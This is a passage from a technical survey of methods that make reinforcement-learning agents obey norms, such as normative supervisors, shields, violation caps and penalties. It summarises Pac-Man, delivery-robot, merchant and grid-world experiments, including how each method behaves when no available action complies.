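If the light is red and turning is safe, the supervisor starts with the facts "red" and "safe", and the derivation runs as follows:

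- Rule 1 applies because "red" is a fact. No rule supports entering the junction, so the prover concludes O(¬enter).
- That conclusion makes rule 2 apply. Nothing opposes it, so the prover concludes O(¬straight).
- Rule 3 applies too, but so does rule 4, which opposes it. Rule 3 has no priority over rule 4, so the prover cannot conclude O(¬right).
- No rule forbids staying put.

The supervisor therefore removes only the option of driving straight on, and the car turns right, because 6 is more than 5.

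Suppose some junctions have a sign that forbids turning right on red. The designer adds rule 5 (red, sign ⇒ O(¬right)) and gives it priority over rule 4. Where there is a sign, rule 5 overrides the permission and the prover derives O(¬right).

| Situation | Forbidden | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | Nothing | Straight on (8) |
| Red light, not safe to turn | Straight on, right | Stay (5) |
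| Red light, safe to turn | Straight on | Right (6) |
| Red light, safe to turn, sign | Straight on, right | Stay (5) |

The result depends on how the designer writes the rules. If rules 1 and 3 were strict, the permission would have no effect. If rule 1 were an obligation to stop and the permission cancelled it whenever turning was safe, the car would also be free to drive straight on. But the rules are easy to correct. If the car moves to a city that bans all turns on red, the designer can make it comply by deleting rule 4, without retraining it.

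### What the supervisor guarantees

Before each action, the supervisor translates the agent's observations into facts and combines them with the rules to filter the possible actions. Neufeld and colleagues show that any action left after filtering complies with every norm. If no action complies, a separate procedure chooses among the violating ones, and the supervisor logs the situation. The agent therefore never commits an avoidable violation in the current step, as long as the facts are correct and the rules express the norms properly.

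The supervisor's decision does not account for later steps. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a one-way street leading to a private road. When it gets there, it must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. The supervisor does not block the earlier turn into the one-way street because that turn is legal.

The delivery robot that never slips has the same problem. The supervisor allows the robot's first move on the short route, and after that the robot can't avoid the forbidden room. It violates the norm on every delivery, as it would without a supervisor.

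The designer could add a rule that counts setting off on the short route as entering the room. But if the robot was trained without the supervisor, waiting has a Q-value of 7.29 and the compliant route has 5.90, so the robot waits forever when the short route is blocked. If the supervisor also restricts the robot during training, the value of waiting drops to 5.31 and the robot takes the compliant route.

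| Supervisor | What the robot does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original norm, added after training | Goes through the room | 8.10 |
| Extra rule, added after training | Waits forever | 0 |
| Extra rule, active during training | Takes the compliant route | 5.90 |

### Pac-Man with and without a supervisor

The main tests used a Pac-Man maze of 20 × 11 cells with two ghosts that moved at random. Counts-as rules connected the vegan norm to Pac-Man's moves by treating any move that could end in eating a ghost as eating one. For example, if Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a ghost that a power pellet has made "scared" is at (2, 5), the supervisor blocks the move north to (2, 4) because the ghost could arrive there at the same moment.

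The 2021 tests ran for 100 games each. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 1,000 games with an agent trained on 250 games. The table shows results for agents that had learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "vegetarian" norm protects only the blue ghost, and the "cautious" version of the vegan norm also keeps Pac-Man away from power pellets.

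| Test | Norm | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 0.89 | 0.81 | 87% | 1,504 |
| 2021 | Vegan | 0 | 0 | 92% | 1,212 |
| 2021 | Vegetarian | 0.01 | 0.79 | 94% | 1,414 |
| 2022 | None | 0.87 | 0.87 | 90.9% | 1,608 |
| 2022 | Vegan | 0.023 | 0.020 | 90.7% | 1,210 |
| 2022 | Vegetarian | 0 | 0.79 | 89.3% | 1,344 |
| 2022 | Vegan, cautious | 0 | 0 | 13.9% | 28 |

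In the longer tests of 1,000 games, the supervisor did not repeat its perfect record from 2021, but it reduced the number of ghosts eaten under the vegan norm by 98%. Pac-Man won about as often as before. His score fell by 398 points, about 340 of which he had been earning from ghosts.

The supervisor's log helped explain the remaining violations. In almost all of them, Pac-Man was in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost on each side, so even standing still could end in eating one. In one game, he was in a dead end with a ghost blocking the way out. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these are the only two situations in which he has no move that complies with the vegan norm.

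The supervisor can apply a norm correctly to the facts it has when Pac-Man chooses a move and still fail to stop him from eating a ghost. In a test of the vegetarian norm, Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same time. The ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose his move, so no rule forbade the move. The game then made the ghost scared, and Pac-Man ate it.

The cautious norm prevented all violations but made Pac-Man play much worse. He doesn't need power pellets to win, but avoiding them gave ghosts more places to trap him. He also had not learned that the pellets were forbidden, so his policy kept selecting moves towards them. When the supervisor blocked such a move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, as when the delivery robot waits in the depot, and Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost caught him.

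The supervisor normally considers only the present state, but the software can keep selected facts from earlier steps. Neufeld and colleagues used this for a norm that let Pac-Man eat any ghost once he had eaten one. In 1,000 games, he ate 97 ghosts and committed 55 violations, compared with 43 ghosts, all of them violations, under the ordinary vegan norm. The researchers suspect that, because the later, permitted ghosts earned points, he learned to get into positions where the first violation was unavoidable. That would resemble norm avoidance, but the rise from 43 violations to 55 is small enough to be chance.

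On a laptop, SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per query in the vegan tests, and at most 97 milliseconds. It rarely processed more than 50 rules, and its running time grows only in proportion to their total length. This is fast enough to play Pac-Man, but one query per step would add about six hours to a training run of 20 million steps.

### Working out the answers in advance

Many of these queries repeat earlier ones. Neufeld therefore proposed a normative filter, a table of answers computed before training. The theorem prover counts the violations for every action under every combination of the labels that the norms mention. The agent can then look up the result instead of waiting for the prover. In the merchant's world, the filter reduced training time by 99.5%, and building it took less time than it saved over 500 training episodes.

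The filter brings back the exponential growth that affects temporal-logic formulas. With five actions and 1.1 milliseconds per query, a filter for 20 labels would take about an hour and a half to build, and one for 30 labels more than two months. If the designer knows which combinations of labels never occur, the software could skip them.

The filter also uses a better test for violations. The original supervisor looked for actions that the rules explicitly forbade, which causes problems when an obligation can be met in several ways. Suppose the merchant must negotiate when bandits attack, and both giving up its goods and singing count as negotiating. Turning the obligation to negotiate into an obligation to do each of these creates a conflict, because the merchant can take only one action at a time.

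The revised supervisor adds each possible action to the facts in turn. It then counts as a violation anything obligatory that the prover can't show is true. The prover can show that the merchant is negotiating if it sings or gives up its goods, so the supervisor allows both actions and blocks fighting.

### Explaining a blocked action

In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) replaced SPINdle with an answer set programming solver, which searches for sets of facts that satisfy the logical rules describing a problem. Their supervisor counts how many norms each action would violate, lets through only the actions with the lowest count, and can explain the result.

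The test used a simulated taxi that must take passengers to their destinations but must go somewhere safe in a hurricane. If a passenger asks to go east and the taxi goes west, the supervisor can print the chain of rules behind this choice. A hurricane counts as an emergency. In an emergency, the taxi must be in a safe place or head towards one if it isn't. The shelter counts as safe and is to the west.

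Over 100 episodes, the supervisor reduced violations from an average of 20.0 per episode to 14.2. The taxi's failures to head for safety when it had to fell from about seven per episode to zero. But the share of passengers delivered also fell, from 98% to 55%, because the taxi sometimes waited in a safe place until the episode ended. The norms require some of this waiting, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the lost deliveries a better policy could have made.

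### Planning several steps ahead

A supervisor can prevent future violations only if it has a model of what might happen next. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) use answer set programming to plan k steps ahead. They call the resulting change to the agent's behaviour a policy fix.

The designer must supply rules that list the possible results of each action, without probabilities, much like the model for an absolute shield. The software also needs the agent's ranking of actions in each state, which it can get from the Q-values. One part of the program generates sequences of k actions, and another checks each sequence against everything the environment might do. In the strict version, the solver rejects any sequence that could lead to a violation and chooses the remaining one that best fits the agent's ranking. The agent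 takes the first action, and the software plans again. Unlike a shield, which has to deal with every state in advance, this method plans only from states the agent reaches.

With k = 1, the method amounts to the 2022 supervisor, so the delivery robot still goes through the room. With k = 2, the solver finds the violation and rejects the short route. But waiting still has a higher Q-value than taking the compliant route, so the robot may wait forever. In one experiment, Adam and Eiter penalised plans that return to an earlier state. A large enough penalty would make the robot take the compliant route.

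If the robot can slip into the room from the compliant route, the strict version makes it wait, just as an absolute shield does. A more lenient version subtracts the penalty for the worst possible outcome from the expected return. Both routes then incur the full penalty, however unlikely a slip is. The robot takes the short route if the penalty is below 8.10 and waits if it is higher. It never takes the compliant route, although an ordinary penalty between 2.57 and 131 would make it do so.

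Adam and Eiter tested the lenient version in a game called Gardener, in which an agent crosses a 100 × 100 grid to reach a target. After the agent had learned to take the quickest route, a new norm forbade it to step on plants, which stay still, or frogs, which move unpredictably. To save time, the planner used only the part of the grid within five cells of the agent.

| Steps planned | Plants killed, no frogs | Time per step | Plants and frogs killed | Time per step |
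|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 11.2 | – | 6.8 | – |
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.27 s | 3.0 | 0.42 s |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.27 s | 2.6 | 0.51 s |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 1.7 | 1.4 s |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.7 | 6.5 s |

With only plants, planning further ahead more than halved the violations compared with one-step planning. With frogs, planning six steps ahead instead of four took over four times as long and brought no improvement, probably because the planner has to allow for every path a frog might take.

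Planning further ahead mattered less in Pac-Man. In the maze from the supervisor tests, planning one step ahead reduced the number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.65 to 0.02. Planning six steps ahead didn't reduce it further, but it raised the win rate from 91% to 95%. In a larger maze with four ghosts, going from one step to six reduced the number eaten from 0.09 to 0.03 and raised the win rate from 78% to 88%. The planner's average time per step was at most 54 milliseconds.

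Policy fixes cover maintenance norms, which apply at every step, and the designer can give violations different penalties. Some norms with time limits can be written as maintenance norms if the state includes a clock. In a third experiment, a network router had to delete low-priority data after 10 time steps and keep high-priority data for at least 20. Because the state recorded the age of each item, the planner could check both norms at every step. Across five scenarios, violations fell from 5,290 to 370 for low-priority data and from 287 to 88 for high-priority data. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where high-priority data filled the router's memory and made violations unavoidable.

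A planner can still miss a deadline that lies beyond its planning horizon. If the delivery robot has to deliver before a bell that rings on the seventh action, it must leave the depot at once. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds no violation in waiting, and by the time the bell comes within its horizon, the robot can no longer deliver in time.

Adam and Eiter intend policy fixes to be temporary, until somebody can retrain the agent with the new norm. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (2025) combines planning in answer set programming with norm-guided training to teach new norms on the fly to agents that use deep neural networks. Its planner also needs a logical description of what the agent's actions do, so the approach still requires some knowledge of the environment.

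## What does each kind of agent do when no action complies?

In Adam and Eiter's experiment, when high-priority data filled the router's memory, the router broke a norm whatever it did. Neufeld calls this a normative deadlock, a state in which every available action violates at least one norm. An agent's behavior in a deadlock depends on how its designer built the norms into it.

### How deadlocks arise

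A deadlock can arise by chance, as when two scared ghosts trap a Pac-Man who must not eat them. An agent can also cause one through its own earlier choices. In Neufeld's example, the car turns into the one-way street, where it is not allowed to reverse or to enter the private road at the end.

Adding a supervisor after training makes this more likely. The car learned its route without the norms, so its Q-values are still higher for the one-way street. If it had trained with the norms, it could have learned a lower value for that street.

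*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar case on a two-lane road. A car is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a "no overtaking" sign. A planner with a short horizon detects no problem until the car is close to the sign, when a breach may be unavoidable. The proposed system reacts as soon as the sign is within sensor range and moves the car back to the right-hand lane in good time.

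A designer can also forbid the positions that lead to a trap. Neufeld and colleagues kept the Pac-Man that may eat only orange ghosts out of certain cells when a ghost was near. In 100 games, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one to none. In 1,000 later games, a better-trained agent ate none with or without the rule, so it is unclear how much the rule helps. Such rules can also be too broad. When the researchers barred the vegan Pac-Man from whole regions around the power pellets, it ate no ghosts but lost every game, because some of the food it needed was in those regions.

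Some conflicts disappear once the designer gives one norm priority. Suppose a driver must keep to the speed limit but ought to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. If the second norm has priority, the supervisor treats speeding as compliant. Neufeld thinks this is right when the agent could not have prevented the conflict. If the agent caused it, a small penalty might still be useful to discourage the agent from causing such conflicts.

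Priorities of this kind settle only direct contradictions, where one norm requires what another forbids. The bans on entering the private road and on reversing don't contradict each other, but the car's position makes it impossible to obey both.

### Shields outside their safe states

A shield guarantees compliance only in states from which the agent can still keep the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues place a shield after the agent to replace unsafe actions with safe ones, which works only if a safe action exists.

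*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shield that covers the case where no action complies. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield blocks the first. The shield divides the other two probabilities by their sum, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. If it blocks all three, the sum is 0 and the division is impossible, so the agent follows a default policy instead. The definition doesn't specify that policy. It could be braking, for example, but the shield doesn't guarantee that braking complies.

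Another solution is to rule out deadlocks before the agent starts. The method in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first verifies that the requirements are realizable, meaning that the agent can always find an action that satisfies them. If the agent then proposes an unsafe action, an optimiser looks for a good safe replacement, such as the one closest to the agent's choice. If the optimiser runs out of time, the method uses any safe action. A designer can learn from the check in advance that a set of norms can conflict, but still has to decide which norm should give way.

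Shields that work with probabilities can choose the least risky action. In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's backup policy only minimizes the probability of a violation, so it can still rank actions when all of them carry some risk. But if every action is certain to break the rule, they all have a risk of 1, and the policy does not favor a minor breach over a serious one.

### Choosing the lesser evil

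A normative supervisor can compare violations because it has the individual norms. When no action complied, the supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues tested in 2022 ran a second procedure called LesserEvil. For each action, it added the assumption that the action was obligatory, ran the theorem prover again and calculated

score = rules applied − rules defeated

A rule that forbids the action counts as defeated because it contradicts the assumption. The supervisor passed the highest-scoring actions to the agent, which chose among them by Q-value. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The procedure took 45.6 milliseconds on average, about 40 times as long as an ordinary query, but Pac-Man seldom needed it.

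The demonstration used a contrary-to-duty obligation: if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so while standing still. In one recorded state, one scared ghost was directly to his east and another was round a corner to the north-west. Moving east or west would have violated both the ban on eating ghosts and the new obligation, so the supervisor recommended only standing still.

This score depends on how the designer writes the norms, since a prohibition that needs three rules can count for more than a prohibition that needs only one. Neufeld's revised supervisor instead counts the violations each action would cause.

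Suppose the delivery robot is outside the forbidden room and can only go in or leave its parcel in the corridor. Leaving the parcel ends the episode without a reward and violates a norm against unattended parcels. Each action violates one norm, so the supervisor allows both. The robot goes in because going in has a Q-value of 9 and leaving the parcel has a Q-value of 0. If another norm forbids taking parcels into the room, going in violates two norms, so the robot leaves the parcel.

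Counting violations treats them all as equally bad, so injuring someone ranks as better than both littering and parking badly. Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), instead give norms priorities and weights. Among the conflicting norms with the highest priority, their agent obeys the compatible set with the greatest total weight. They also point out that in some deontic logics a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory, so software has to contain the conflict before it can reason about what to do.

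### Multipliers under an impossible constraint

For an agent with a violation cap, the Lagrange multiplier rises whenever violations exceed the cap. If someone always switches the robot on outside the door, it commits one violation per delivery whether it goes in or leaves the parcel. With a single cap of 0.2 for both kinds of violation and a step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.4 per delivery and reaches 400 after 1,000 deliveries. The robot still goes in every time, because both actions incur the same penalty.

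Separate caps of 0.2 for each norm don't help. The robot would eventually alternate between the two violations, committing each about half the time, and both multipliers would keep rising.

Proofs about these methods usually exclude cases where no action complies. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), for example, relies on Slater's condition, the assumption that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

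In an experiment in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), a simulated agent had to reach a goal. For the first 7.5 million training steps, it also had to satisfy an impossible constraint, which was never to touch the ground. A feasible constraint replaced it for the last 2.5 million steps. With ordinary updates, the multiplier kept growing during the impossible phase. The value network's error then diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed.

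Roy's remedy is to make the multipliers and the weight of the task add up to 1. For K constraints, the multipliers are

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

and the task gets the remaining weight, λ₀. The algorithm adjusts the numbers z₁ to z_K, while a₀ is there to reserve a share for the task. In the same experiment, both the multiplier and the network's error stayed within bounds.

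The remedy keeps learning stable by keeping the numbers in the algorithm small, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. An agent under an impossible constraint can still lose almost all incentive to do its task. With one constraint and a₀ = 0, raising z from 0 to 5 raises the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.993 and lowers the task's weight from 0.5 to 0.007, so a violation counts 148 times as much as an equal amount of reward.

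Something similar happened when constraints were possible but hard to satisfy together. Roy's agent learned to satisfy five constraints but made no progress towards its goal. Roy then added a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The task reward was multiplied by its own weight or the new constraint's multiplier, whichever was larger. The agent then learned to reach the goal while satisfying the other constraints. This method helps an agent that has settled on doing nothing too early, but no weighting lets an agent satisfy an impossible constraint.

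### The cheapest violation

An agent with fixed penalties needs no special procedure for deadlocks, because it maximises its return as usual. For the robot outside the door, let p be the penalty for entering the room and q the penalty for leaving the parcel. Going in is worth 9 − p and leaving the parcel is worth −q, so the robot goes in whenever p − q is less than 9.

| Penalty for entering | Penalty for leaving the parcel | Value of entering | Value of leaving the parcel | Choice |
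|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −5 | Enter |
| 100 | 100 | −91 | −100 | Enter |
| 10 | 5 | −1 | −5 | Enter |
| 20 | 5 | −11 | −5 | Leave the parcel |

The robot commits whichever violation gives it the highest total reward after penalties, which may be the one with the larger penalty. Once it is at the door, raising both penalties by the same amount doesn't change its choice. Raising them does matter in the depot, where a penalty of 5 per violation is already enough to make the robot take the compliant route and avoid the deadlock.

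A designer who wants the agent to break a particular norm when no action complies with all of them has to know how much reward is at stake. Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* describes tuning penalties by trial and error as unwieldy when norms conflict. It adds that penalties chosen this way don't guarantee that the best policy minimises violations.

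### The pacifist merchant

When compliance ranks above the task, the reward is no longer part of this comparison, but the agent still needs to distinguish between violations. Neufeld tested this in 2024 with the merchant, under norms like those in the restraining-bolt tests.

These "pacifist" norms forbid the merchant to enter a dangerous area. If bandits attack it there, it can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by unloading its goods, and the norms require it to negotiate. The merchant has to cross one of the two dangerous areas, so it should unload if bandits attack it there and avoid the other area.

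Neufeld first trained the merchant with norm-guided reinforcement learning, which ranks compliance above the task. The merchant took the right route but fought the bandits. Being in the dangerous area already violated a norm, so every action there received the same compliance penalty of −1. Fighting and unloading had equal Q-values for compliance, so the merchant chose between them by task reward and fought, which let it keep its goods.

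Violation counting adds a step between compliance and the task. The agent now chooses an action as follows:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q-value for compliance.
2. Of these, keep the actions that violate the fewest norms in the present state.
3. Of these, take the action with the highest Q-value for the task.

| Action under attack | Compliance penalty | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 | 2 |
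| Unload | −1 | 1 |

Fighting and unloading tie in the first step, but fighting violates both the duty to negotiate and the ban on entering. The second step therefore leaves only unloading, and the retrained merchant gave up its goods. The theorem prover returns the penalty and the count in one run, so the second step needs no further queries.

A normative restraining bolt also solves this problem by giving each violation its own penalty. The ordered version by Neufeld and colleagues calculates these penalties from a ranking. Neufeld's 2024 method avoids choosing penalties of different sizes because their effects are hard to predict in complex environments.

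Neufeld then tested a map with four dangerous areas. After crossing the first, the merchant could either enter the second and face no danger after that, or avoid it and have to cross the other two later. The merchant entered the second area and negotiated whenever bandits attacked. It committed a violation it could have avoided at that moment, but this led to fewer violations in total.

### What violation counting minimises

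Neufeld concludes that this policy minimises the expected total number of violations, with later ones discounted. The proof establishes something narrower. The quantity in it is

E[ Σ γᵗ (1 − complianceₜ) ]

where complianceₜ is 1 if the action at step t violates nothing and 0 otherwise. A step that violates one norm adds as much to this sum as a step that violates five. The policy therefore minimises the expected discounted number of non-compliant steps, which can differ from the number of norms violated.

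Suppose the delivery robot can leave a corridor in two ways. Going through a laboratory takes one non-compliant step, which violates three norms because the robot enters a forbidden room, brings in food and sets off an alarm. Crossing a freshly washed floor takes two steps that each violate one norm. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot violates no norms afterwards.

| Way out | Discounted non-compliant steps | Discounted norms violated |
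|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | 3 |
| Washed floor | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

The robot goes through the laboratory, which violates three norms, instead of crossing the washed floor, which would violate two. The number of violated norms doesn't affect the choice, because the first step of the procedure has already discarded the washed floor based on the Q-values for compliance, which are −1 and −1.9.

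Even when two routes have the same number of non-compliant steps, the robot may take the one that violates more norms, because it counts only the violations of its next move. For example, two routes might each have a compliant first move and a non-compliant second move, which violates three norms on the shorter route and one on the longer route. At the start, both routes have a compliance Q-value of −0.9 and neither first move violates a norm, so the robot chooses by task reward and takes the shorter route. By the time the counts differ, it can no longer change routes. Counting violations worked in the merchant's case because both options were available in the state where the counts differed.

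The designer could fix both examples simply by making the compliance penalty equal to the number of norms violated and letting the agent learn Q-values from that. The laboratory would then have a value of −3 and the washed floor −1.9. In the other example, the routes would have values of −2.7 and −0.9. The merchant would still unload. These penalties would stay in a separate table from the task reward, so nobody would have to weigh them against the reward for a delivery.

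This would minimise the expected discounted number of violations but would still weight all violations equally. Neufeld suggests weighting violations in future work, to handle dilemmas where one of two incompatible norms matters more. The ordered restraining bolt handles such dilemmas by keeping a separate count for each norm.

### Training with norms and supervising at run time

Training can teach an agent to avoid deadlocks, and a supervisor can block avoidable violations that the agent would still commit after training. Neufeld tested both methods, separately and together, in the 2022 Pac-Man experiments. The agent was forbidden to eat any ghost, in both a small maze with one ghost and a large maze with two.

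| Maze | Training with norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Small | No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small | Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Small | Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| Large | No | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Large | No | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Large | Yes | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
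| Large | Yes | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the small maze, combining the supervisor with training clearly worked best. The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made Pac-Man play badly, because it blocked moves he had learned to rely on. Training alone let him play well but left 142 violations. With both, he ate only one ghost, when they reached the power pellet at the same moment, and won more games than any other agent.

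The benefit was smaller in the large maze, where ghosts could trap Pac-Man between them. Adding norm-guided training to the supervisor cut the number of ghosts eaten from 43 to 21, presumably because Pac-Man had learned to avoid some of the traps. The difference between 34 and 21 and the slightly lower win rate could both be due to chance. These agents learned from a weighted sum of task reward and penalties because the agent with a strict ranking never left its starting position.

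Another test in the large maze allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. A single forbidden ghost can rarely trap him, so deadlocks were rare. The supervisor alone prevented every violation in 1,000 games, while an agent trained with the norms and no supervisor ate 20 orange ghosts. Training therefore helped most where deadlocks were common, and the supervisor was more reliable where Pac-Man nearly always had a compliant move.

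Combining a trained agent with a supervisor can also increase violations. On the map with four dangerous areas, the trained merchant enters the second area to avoid two later ones. A supervisor that checks only the present step would block that move, because a compliant one is available, and would send the merchant through both later areas. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to account for future violations, for example by using the agent's Q-values for compliance.

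## Which approach learns faster, and which violates less?

Most of the Pac-Man results so far count only the ghosts an agent eats after training, not those it eats while learning. For a robot or a car, violations during training can be real accidents. Comparing penalties with hard constraints therefore requires measuring violations both during and after training, as well as how much experience the agent needs to learn its task.

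An approach can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the delivery robot never slips and the penalty for entering the forbidden room is 3, above the break-even penalty of 2.44. During training, it picks one of its three actions at random on 10% of its decisions in the depot, so even with correct Q-values it goes through the room about 34 times in 1,000 deliveries. After training, the random choices stop and it never enters the room. With a shield, it stays out of the room both during and after training. A robot that never leaves the depot also has no violations, so violation counts mean little without the rate of task success.

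### Why a penalised agent has to violate

An agent without a model learns about a penalty by incurring it. Suppose all the robot's Q-values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trip through the room, the penalty lowers the Q-value of the step into the room to −1.5. The Q-value of setting off on the short route is still 0, because the robot updated it before reaching the room. The second trip lowers it to −0.68.

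Two violations may be tolerable, but a robot that stores its Q-values in a table has to learn to avoid each forbidden room separately. A neural network can generalise from one room to another, though it may do so wrongly. Caps and rankings have the same drawback when the agent learns from experience which actions lead to violations.

A shield uses a model to identify which actions could violate the norm, so the agent doesn't need to violate the norm to learn about it. The agent also has fewer actions to try, which can speed up learning. But if the model overestimates the risk of a violation, the shield also blocks harmless actions, and the agent may never find the best compliant policy.

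### Masking against penalties

An older experiment on the rules of a strategy game shows how much blocking can speed up learning. At any moment, most commands a player could give are invalid, for instance because the chosen square has no unit. A designer can penalise invalid commands or mask them by setting their probability to practically zero before the agent chooses.

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) compared reward penalties with hard constraints, using PPO in a simple strategy game. The agent earned a reward of 1 for harvesting a resource and another 1 for returning it to base. It trained for 500,000 steps, in games of up to 200 steps. A randomly chosen square contains a unit that can take orders about 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map, but only 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. The table shows the average return per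 game at the end of training, over four runs.

| Map | Masking | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.1% of training and reached a return of 40 after 9% to 18%. On the three larger maps, the penalised agents took between 0.4% and 3.4% of training to find a first reward, and they never learned to harvest. However, in all but one setting, the penalty almost entirely stopped them from giving orders to empty squares.

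Agents with neither a mask nor a penalty also failed on the larger maps, with returns of at most 1. Much of the benefit of masking therefore came from reducing the number of commands to search through. Masking would help less with most norms, because they forbid only a few of the available actions. In the depot, the shield removes one of the delivery robot's three actions. An invalid command also achieves nothing, so the agent has no incentive to issue one, whereas breaking a norm often increases its reward.

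### Shields in MiniGridSafe

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) tested shields on hazards that are closer to norms. Their MiniGridSafe is a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile agents, and its software automatically generates the model a shield needs. They trained PPO agents with and without shields and averaged the results over five runs. All the agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for a violation, so the experiment compares a penalty alone with a penalty plus a shield.

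In the first world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. One shield allowed actions with a risk of up to 1%, and the other allowed up to 0.1%. With either shield, agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. Without a shield, they reached a reasonable reward but slipped in throughout training.

The size of the penalty may partly explain this. Slipping into lava reduces an agent's return by up to 2, because the agent incurs the penalty and loses the reward for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, each step of delay reduces the return by about 0.01, so a 1% risk of lava is worth taking if it saves more than two steps. PPO also chooses actions partly at random during training, so an agent next to lava may step into it by chance.

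In the second world, another agent patrolled the grid, and each step reduced the reward by 0.01. The shield allowed no risk of capture, even if the patrolling agent made the worst possible moves for the learner. Shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Unshielded agents never learned to evade the patrol well, and their rewards stayed low. The shield helped on all three measures because the agent only had to learn the way to the goal.

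However, the shields had a correct model of each world from the start, while the other agents had to learn the hazards from experience. Training-step counts leave out the work of making that model. This takes almost no work when software can generate the model from a simulator, but for a real building somebody has to write it.

### When the shield has to learn too

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave their shield less information. It starts with a list of each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, their method uses the agent's experience to estimate a range for each probability and computes a new shield.

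In the default version, the shield calculates risk using the worst probabilities in these ranges. It allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk of a violation over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action meets this limit, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. On 5% of steps, the agent tries a random action that the shield doesn't check, which provides information but allows some violations.

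The researchers compared this adaptive shield with a penalty alone and with a shield that used the true probabilities. They ran each configuration 100 times in five small environments. In most of them, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. Agents with only a penalty generally committed more violations.

The trained agents differed most in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses either a safe road or a more rewarding but dangerous one and follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in.

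| Agent | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In gravity, the agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. The adaptive agent earned less than half that reward because it did not know the probabilities.

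Brorholt and colleagues describe the penalty as strong, but the more frequent positive rewards outweighed it. Discounting probably contributed, since a penalty 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its size when the discount factor is 0.9. A larger penalty or a higher discount factor might have worked better, so these results don't show that penalties must fail in such environments. Shields can also fail if they don't look far enough ahead. In crossroads, adaptive shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were again unsafe.

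The experiments also show how a shield can keep agents from useful experience. An adaptive shield blocks actions with a high worst-case risk, which include untried actions as well as dangerous ones. When agents could explore randomly only among the actions the shield allowed, they stopped trying new ones once they had an acceptable route. As a result, they missed better routes in gravity and in "antlion", where the agent has to walk round a predator.

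Too much caution can make the final policy less safe. In a task where one aircraft had to avoid another, the shield kept the agent on a mediocre route because it had more data about that route than about the alternatives. The trained agent committed violations in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% threshold. Shields that assumed the most favorable probabilities within each range let the agent explore more.

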